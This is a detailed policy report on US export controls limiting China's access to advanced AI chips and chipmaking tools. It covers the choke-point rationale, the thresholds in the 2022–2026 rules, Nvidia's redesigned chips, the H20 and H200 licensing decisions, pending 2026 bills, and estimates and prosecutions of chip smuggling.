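# The campaign to limit China's AI by controlling chips: its advocates, its rules and its results

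## The case for controlling chips, and who makes it

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions took their present form on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department under President Biden issued rules covering both. Two administrations have since tightened, loosened and rewritten them. Their most committed supporters are a loose network of think-tank analysts, officials and members of Congress who see chips as Washington's strongest means of influencing China's AI. They are often called "China hawks", mostly by people outside the network, but they disagree about much, including what the controls are for.

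They share an argument about choke points. A choke point is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny others access to it. AI chips pass through several, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. These chips provide compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, so whoever controls the choke points should be able to limit how much compute China gets.

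### Why chips and not software

In November 2018 the Commerce Department opened a review of which emerging technologies to control, AI among them. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, considered the candidates within AI and arrived at hardware by elimination. Controls on general-purpose AI software would not work, because American firms deliberately give it away so that outside developers will improve it for free and new hires will already know it. The underlying algorithms were in published research, some of it decades old. Existing rules already covered the data sets with military uses, and controls on the rest would have hurt American research while barely slowing anyone else's.

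*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why hardware is easier to control than AI's other inputs. Large-scale AI is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a big building that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold them, whereas anyone who has a file can copy it. They are quantifiable, so a government can count them and measure what they do. Finally, a few companies dominate the hardest steps in making them.

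The case for controls depends on a country being unable to make up for the loss of advanced chips by using more of the older ones. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann addressed this in CSET's *AI Chips* (2020). Smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy, so at scale the power bill for older chips exceeds what the buyer saved on them. Khan and Mann estimated that using older AI chips raises costs and delays tenfold or more. Even a partial denial can therefore work, by making the same AI slower and more expensive to build.

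### Who holds each step

Khan counts more than 1,000 steps in making an advanced chip in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). Only a few of them matter to the argument for controlling chips.

Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips, with AMD some way behind. Both are American, and neither owns a factory. Their engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors with specialized design software. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor lead the market for this software. Mentor belongs to Siemens of Germany but keeps most of its staff in the United States.

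Flynn put American firms' share of the world market for chipmaking tools at 47 percent, Japanese firms' at 30 percent and Dutch firms' at 17 percent. The scarcest of these tools is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the kind that uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and when Flynn wrote, it was producing a few dozen a year at $116 million each. ASML and its Japanese competitors sell the previous generation, known as immersion machines. The United States makes neither kind, though it supplies parts for ASML's. American firms, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strong in the tools that etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip.

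Only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia relies on TSMC. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a "node" and labels it in nanometers (nm). Each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors into a given area. China's best manufacturer, SMIC, reached 7 nm without EUV machines and has had great trouble getting further.

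An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor to keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. A shortage of this memory can limit production at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cites an estimate that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025, but enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

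The United States has more leverage over some parts of this chain than others. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, in FDD (2025), lists lithography, HBM and design software as inputs that China cannot reliably make. But its advocacy arm, in FDD Action (2026), concedes that Washington has little direct control over memory and packaging (the assembly of processor and memory into one unit), and tells Congress to concentrate on fabrication. The two tightest chokepoints, EUV lithography and leading-edge fabrication, are mostly outside the United States.

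### Four claims that could be false

Stripped of its rhetoric, the case for the controls comes to this:

1. The most advanced AI takes enormous and growing amounts of compute.
2. China cannot, for some years, make enough good chips of its own.
3. The United States and its allies can keep foreign chips, and the tools to make more, out of Chinese hands.
4. The lead that results matters for security.

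McGuire reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2026 that compute would probably be the "decisive factor" in the contest. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the technology has changed and a hardware-centered view of AI no longer fits it.

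Even supporters of chip controls acknowledge that the hardware needed for any particular dangerous ability shrinks every year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes this to improvements in both chips and algorithms (CNAS 2024). The computing power needed to match the best American model can rise while the amount needed to build, say, a competent hacking tool falls. Controls meant to prevent the hacking tool have to keep widening, while those meant to keep China behind the United States may not. Much of the disagreement over the controls' goals stems from this difference.

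China's output of computing power is the power of each chip multiplied by the number made. Even after doubling the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, McGuire got about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025. A Chinese breakthrough in tools or memory, or a way of making very large numbers of weaker chips, would refute the claim.

The claim about denial is the one most within American control, and it depends more on law, policing and diplomacy than on engineering. The claim about security is the hardest to test. Khan's worries in 2021 were fairly concrete: weapons design, code-breaking, military AI and surveillance. Later writing describes much higher stakes. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls were always more about the pursuit of far more powerful AI than about semiconductors. A lead of a year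 or two may hardly seem worth a trade war to someone who expects AI to become merely a useful military technology, but someone who expects a second industrial revolution within the decade will accept almost any sacrifice for that lead.

### Where the idea came from

The political scientists Farrell and Newman supplied the theory in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend toward hubs and spokes because newcomers attach themselves to whoever already has the most connections, users gain by joining the system that others use, and the firms at the center learn faster than the rest. The hubs are mostly in rich democracies, above all the United States. Businesses built these networks for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

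To cut others off from a network, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. Farrell and Newman studied bank messaging, where the United States and its allies could both monitor others and cut them off "so long as they agree", and the internet, where Washington could monitor others by itself but could not shut other states out. They did not study chips, and supply chains appear in a footnote as anecdotal evidence. They also argued that such networks resist change in the short to medium term but may change later. That is a serious qualification for a policy built on choke points, since the target has every reason to build a way around them.

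Within months Khan had applied the idea to semiconductors. His December 2019 CSET brief, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, cited Farrell and Newman and named lithography as the primary choke point in China's chip supply. It predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

Khan's 2021 paper argued that governments should first deny China the tools and materials for advanced chip factories, then restrict design software if that failed. Controls on chips themselves came last and would cover only military, surveillance and similar uses, so ordinary Chinese companies could keep buying them. Khan reasoned that exporters would have leverage over China only while it depended on them for chips. He also estimated how much more China's chips would cost to use than the 5 nm chips then at the leading edge. They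 would cost about five times as much if China could make nothing at 16 nm or below, 13 times as much with a cutoff at 28 nm, and 25 times as much with one at 45 nm. But China already had many factories at the older nodes and was developing tools for them, so Khan thought the 45 nm cutoff would hold less well than the other two.

Flynn had argued that chips were "not yet" a good target, because banning chips without also banning chipmaking tools would give Chinese firms a financial incentive to make replacements.

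The Biden administration went further than either. In a speech on September 16, 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan dropped the old "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022). He said that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He cited that year's sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent harm. The circle of people making the case for controls was small. Tarun Chhabra, the official who explained the speech at Brookings two weeks later (Brookings 2022), had co-written a CSET paper in February 2020, shortly before Khan and Mann published theirs.

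The rules arrived three weeks after the speech. They work through a few legal devices, which come up constantly from here on:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls.
- An export license is government permission for a sale or transfer that the rules otherwise forbid. When BIS applies a "presumption of denial", a requirement to get a license is in practice a ban.
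- The Entity List names foreign organizations that may receive controlled goods only under license.
- The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. Every advanced chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so Washington can forbid a Taiwanese company to make a chip for a Chinese customer.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, wrote the account that most people still use. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (October 2022) describes four linked restrictions, which deny China advanced AI chips, the software to design them, the tools to manufacture them, and the components to build those tools. Allen approved of the combined policy, which he described as "strangling with an intent to kill". When news of the chip ban came out alone in September, critics said it would hand Nvidia's Chinese customers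 to its Chinese rivals. Allen thought their reasoning was sound but took in only one of the four restrictions. A Chinese designer with new customers would still need American software and a foreign factory, a Chinese factory would still need foreign tools, and a Chinese toolmaker would still need American parts.

The rules departed from Khan's plan by ending civilian sales of the most powerful chips. Allen attributes this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which channels commercial technology to the armed forces and so makes it futile to ban military sales without cutting off the whole country. His evidence was that when the Obama administration banned sales of Intel's Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, the centers went on buying them through shell companies. Flynn had used an Intel ban of the same period to argue for leaving chips alone until chipmaking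 tools were under control. In his account, which can be true along with Allen's, China put its own processors into a supercomputer called TaihuLight, which became the fastest in the world, and its chip industry gained the income and the experience.

### Who makes the case now, and where they part

Allen remains at CSIS, and The Wire China has called him one of the most influential analysts in Washington on these controls. His emphasis has shifted. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the controls on chipmaking tools matter most and that the execution had been "flawed". He said no American policy would persuade Beijing to stop pursuing self-sufficiency, so the aim should be to make it "as expensive and complicated as possible". CSIS takes no institutional position. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*,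 his colleague Wessner (2026) finds that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

McGuire is probably the most insistent advocate of keeping chips themselves out of China. He spent a decade at the State Department, with a period on Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar case against one product in *The H20 Problem*, and complained that controls tend to arrive after Huawei has stockpiled what they cover. The American Enterprise Institute focuses more on chipmaking tools. Its 2026 paper *The Lithography Loophole* credits the controls with keeping EUV machines from China but faults them for leaving older immersion machines available. CNAS has worked mostly on enforcement, which has included trying to estimate smuggling. CSET mostly publishes analysis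 and is hard to call a campaigner today.

BIS administers the controls within the government. Alan Estevez led it under Biden, and Jeffrey Kessler under Trump. Kessler's position has been awkward. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a figure that supporters of the controls often quote. Six months later the administration said it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far stronger than anything Nvidia could sell there before.

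Members of Congress from both parties have supplied much of the pressure for strict controls. The Republicans include Senator Jim Banks; Representative John Moolenaar, who has chaired the House select committee on China; and Senators Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, who have sponsored bills on chip tracking and chipmaking tools. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is concerned partly about corporate power. In Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), she objects to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, having any influence over the rules. Industry groups have lobbied hard against the bills. The notable exception among AI companies is Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for strict controls.

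These people disagree about what success would look like. The 2022 rules set a ceiling on chip performance, and Allen expected the administration to keep it fixed as chips elsewhere improved. That comes close to freezing China in place. A different goal is to maintain a fixed lead. Suppose the best chip doubles in power every two years. Under a fixed ceiling, the best chip is four times as powerful as the one China may buy after four years, and eight times as powerful after six. If China may buy whatever is 18 months old, the gap stays at about 1.7 times. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that the Trump administration has been planning sales on roughly that 18-month basis. McGuire objects that even an older American chip adds to what China has, because China cannot make anything as good. AI Frontiers finds that neither approach protects the American lead in total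 compute. That seems right, since limiting the power of each chip does not by itself limit how many chips a buyer can combine. Since leaving office, Sullivan has written that Washington still needs a clear definition of success.

The advocates also disagree about allies. Khan argued in 2021 that all the producing countries should apply a control together or not at all, because customers would otherwise turn to non-American suppliers and the American industry would decline. The October 2022 rules did not meet that condition. Allen called them "fundamentally unilateral" at the time and wanted Japan, South Korea and Europe brought in quickly. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) treated the timing as a trade-off between acting alone at once and taking longer to win partners. Patience with allies has since declined. A bill that Ricketts leads, with the Democratic leader Chuck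 Schumer among its sponsors, would give allied governments a chance to restrict their own toolmakers, then apply American controls to those firms if the governments did not act. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML.

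## Deciding which chips and tools to ban

Exporters can't follow a ban on "advanced chips" unless it sets a numerical limit they can check. BIS had to decide how powerful a chip could be before it needed a license, which machines Chinese factories could still buy, which countries besides China to cover, and whether to refuse every license application or judge each one individually. It has changed these decisions every year since 2022.

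### October 2022: two tests, and a way around one

BIS began by sending Nvidia and AMD letters in late August 2022 that limited their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Such a letter binds only the company that receives it and takes effect without public comment. The general rule followed on October 7.

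The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for chips that met two tests at once. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, also had to reach 4,800. The rule tested data exchange because large AI models run on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's main AI chip of the time, the A100, exactly met the first threshold, at 600 gigabytes per second, and slightly exceeded the second, at 4,992.

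Since the ban covered only chips that met both tests, Nvidia could avoid it by changing one specification. It cut the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the newer H100, which became the H800. Both chips could still do arithmetic as fast as the originals.

For tools, BIS based its controls on what a factory made. American equipment needed a license to go to a Chinese factory that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or comparably advanced memory chips. Americans also needed a license to help such a factory, even if the equipment was foreign. BIS presumed denial for most applications, but it promised case-by-case review for tools going to factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or a close partner country.

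Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. BIS later replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

### October 2023: counting power per square millimeter

A year later the agency acknowledged that chips just outside its limits were nearly as good for training AI as those inside. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it dropped the link-speed test and put two measures in its place:

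- **Total processing performance (TPP)** = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation
- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ area of the chip's processor dies, in square millimeters

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The area includes only dies with modern, non-planar transistors, which in practice covers all the logic in a current AI chip.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 19.4. A data-center chip needs a license if its TPP reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its density reaches 5.92. The H100 far exceeds all three thresholds. The H800 does too, and its slower links to other chips no longer exempt it.

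BIS added density to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a license.

BIS created a second band below these limits, in which a seller to China had to notify the agency and wait 25 days for a possible objection. A data-center chip fell into this band if it had a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

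Nvidia responded with the H20. It uses the same large die as the H100 with most of the computing power disabled, and performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the notification band, and its density of 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2. The disabled parts of the die lower the density because they still count as area. On a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, the same performance would have exceeded the density limit.

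| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | License needed under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Neither measure accounts for memory. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing performance but reads from memory about a fifth faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35. When a chatbot writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time fetching the model from memory, so the H20 is much better at running AI models than you would expect from its TPP.

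Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, sent mixed signals about this kind of redesign. In December 2023 she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, she would restrict its export the next day. That same month she said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 stayed legal to sell to China for another 16 months.

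The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS would presume approval for most of these countries, but it would presume denial if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going.

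### December 2024: memory and more tools

Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023 and then imposed their own limits on chipmaking tools. On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted 24 more types of tools and added 140 organizations to the Entity List. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools but exempted some thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. This left regulation of the most important foreign toolmakers to their own governments.

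The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory. BIS set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the memory stack, low enough to cover every kind then in production. This cut off the South Korean supply that Huawei needed to finish its processors. But the limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so each H20 sold in China still included 96 gigabytes of it.

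### The AI Diffusion Rule

These rules still let companies in most of the world, including Malaysia and Brazil, buy any number of H100s without a license, provided they were not Chinese-owned. In its last week, the Biden administration tried to change that with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies were exempt from the restrictions, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China and Russia could buy nothing. The basic cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count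 against the cap. Large cloud companies from the top tier could exceed the caps if they met security standards, kept at least three-quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

BIS also controlled the export of AI models for the first time. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had already published them. Without this control, a Chinese laboratory that could not get the chips to train a model might still obtain one already trained.

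There was a strong argument for the rule. A buyer whom Washington blocks in one country can order from another, and only a worldwide requirement prevents this. Every earlier rule had also limited the power of each chip but let customers outside the restricted countries buy as many as they liked, a weakness the caps addressed.

Most objections concerned the rule's effects outside China. It left 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, out of the top tier. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret and that the rule would drive customers to other suppliers. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), lawyers at Gibson Dunn said they expected the thinking behind the rule to survive the change of president and told clients to prepare.

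The Commerce Department gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. It said the rule's caps on chip exports would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Since nobody had to comply, there is no evidence on whether the rule would have worked.

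The replacement took 18 months, during which the old text remained in the regulations. Companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the old text, including the control on model weights. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In the same document, BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad and, citing the risk of diversion, required licenses for five more countries. These were Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all formerly in the middle tier. Gibson Dunn's forecast looks more accurate now than it did in 2025, though the new requirement exempts American-owned buyers and has no national caps.

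### The H20: banned, then taxed

In April 2025 BIS imposed the kind of control Raimondo had threatened, telling Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. The TPP limit had not covered those speeds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

The ban lasted three months. Huang lobbied intensively, with meetings at the White House and in Beijing, and in July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. AMD got the same assurance for its MI308. In August Becher and others reported that the US government would take 15 percent of the sales in return. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement's legal basis was doubtful. The arrangement also changed the purpose of a license, since an official who believes that a chip endangers national security has no obvious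 reason to accept 15 percent of the proceeds. The Chinese government warned Chinese companies against buying the chips.

### The H200: approved, and mostly undelivered

In December 2025 Trump went further and cleared the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The H200 does arithmetic only as fast as the H800, which Nvidia sold in China until late 2023, but it has full-speed links to other chips and far more memory.

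BIS set the terms in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does not, because its TPP is about 36,000. An exporter must show that American customers can get all they need and that the order will not take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its own customers and keep the chips from military users. The government takes 25 percent, this time as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, which avoids the problem of taxing an export.

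The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. But in July 2026 Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" chips had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Beijing caused much of the delay by issuing its own import licenses case by case. By August it had let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten or so buyers had used allowances of that size, they would have had about a million H200s. By the estimate McGuire cites, that is at least three times the number of chips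 Huawei had the memory to finish in 2025, and Huawei's chips were much weaker. The effects that critics of the H200 decision had warned about were therefore largely avoided, more because of the Chinese government than because of American licensing officers. By December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200.

### Nvidia's case

Nvidia sells to almost everyone these rules affect, and it has fought most of the rules. Huang gave the principle behind its position in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026). He wrote that the country "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". On this view, sales keep foreign developers writing software for American chips, and bans give competitors the income to improve their own chips. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, made much the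 same argument from inside the government and supported Nvidia against stricter controls.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument could still be right. Flynn, who did not sell chips, worried in 2020 that a ban on chips alone would finance Chinese replacements. The argument is weakest when customers will buy every chip Nvidia can make. Each chip sold to China is then one that an American or allied customer does not get, and selling it to that customer instead would not weaken the position of American technology.

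The GAIN AI Act, which Banks introduced in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other adversaries. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others. The Senate passed the measure as part of its annual defense bill, but Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have it removed from the final version. Banks's office said in a release, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the January 2026 terms for the H200 adopted the bill's core principles. The terms' requirements on American supply support that claim.

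Nvidia also lobbied against the bills that followed in 2026, but by December its tone had changed. Huang's second principle was that America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. In his statement, he did not name or endorse any of the pending bills, and said only that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. At the hearing, which was mainly about smuggling and a Singapore customer called Megaspeed, Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

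### The bills of 2026

The AI Overwatch Act, also led by Banks in the Senate, would turn much of the current policy into law. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Companies could still export weaker advanced chips such as the H200 under license, but the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorized users remote access. Congress would have 30 days to block a license, and the department could not issue blanket approvals.

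The bill is lenient for one with hawkish sponsors, since it leaves the H200 decision in place and adds conditions. Its main effect would be to stop the president from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in trade talks. If it became law this month, the minimum ban would last until about June 2028. By then Blackwell would be more than three years old, and a policy of selling older chips might be close to allowing its sale anyway.

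The MATCH Act, the Ricketts bill on chipmaking tools, would restrict both sales and servicing of equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls before American ones applied. These machines need constant maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could gradually disable tools that China already owns. An earlier version of the bill forbade ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

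Neither bill is law. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach both measures to the final text, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. This was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders, according to Faisal, who draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. As of December 4 the negotiators had not released the text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill. They could still be removed, since the GAIN AI Act also reached the final negotiations and was left out.

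## Stopping smuggling and remote rental

Chinese companies have two ways to use restricted chips without a license. One is diversion, the crime of buying chips in the United States or a third country and shipping them to China. The other is rental, in which a company outside China installs the chips in, say, Malaysia and a Chinese customer uses them over a network. The US government and the industry's lawyers disagree about how much of this rental was legal before November 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

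### How much smuggling there is

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. The best-known estimate is from a June 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Tim Fist, who put the number that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Their range is wide because they had to infer the total from press reports of individual deals and other indirect evidence.

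SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported a much larger figure on November 12, 2026. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed to fit under the American limits. The figure comes from a model that tracks AI chips from production to destination. The firm sells the model to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

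The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each one uses. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself and about 1.4 with its share of the server and cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million chips. At 2 kilowatts, which is closer to what a Blackwell chip uses with its overhead, it would run 750,000. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million", which implies 1 kilowatt each and leaves little power for the server and cooling.

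These numbers don't show that CNAS was wrong. CNAS estimated arrivals in a single year, while SemiAnalysis gives a running total without a start date or error range. The mix of chips also changed after 2024, as Blackwell came onto the market.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a follow-up published on December 4, added evidence from public trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, which is what an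 AI server costs.

Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, which would be about 220,000 chips if it consisted of eight-chip servers at $400,000 each. Licensed sales can explain little of it. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the administration allowed them, and these would be worth $2 billion at the same price. Nanos and colleagues also think that more smuggled chips come from the United States than from anywhere else. If so, a policy aimed at Southeast Asia does not target the largest source.

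### What prosecutors have shown

The criminal cases are better evidence than any of the estimates, but they account for far fewer chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that had sent Nvidia chips to China. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips. Prosecutors also charged two other men, who had not pleaded guilty by the time of the announcement.

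In the largest case so far, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a California server maker, in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. The charges are unproven. Grunewald cites reports that a Bangkok company called OBON received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

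Singapore prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in all four federal cases brought since 2025.

According to Chinese financing filings, an online liquor seller's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a company that distributes drones, and that company rents them out inside China to Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Moonshot disputes the filings. Grunewald observes that in most of these cases a little-known company orders far more chips than its business could need, and gets them.

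### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It reportedly rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US officials suspect it of smuggling others into China. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

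The suspicion rests partly on an audit of Megaspeed that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips, leaving some 50,000 missing. It told officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It has not said how many it found there, so outsiders cannot check whether the missing chips have been found.

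Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more than Megaspeed is known to have bought, so if the account is true, there must have been other suppliers. Leong (2026) also raises this point in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*.

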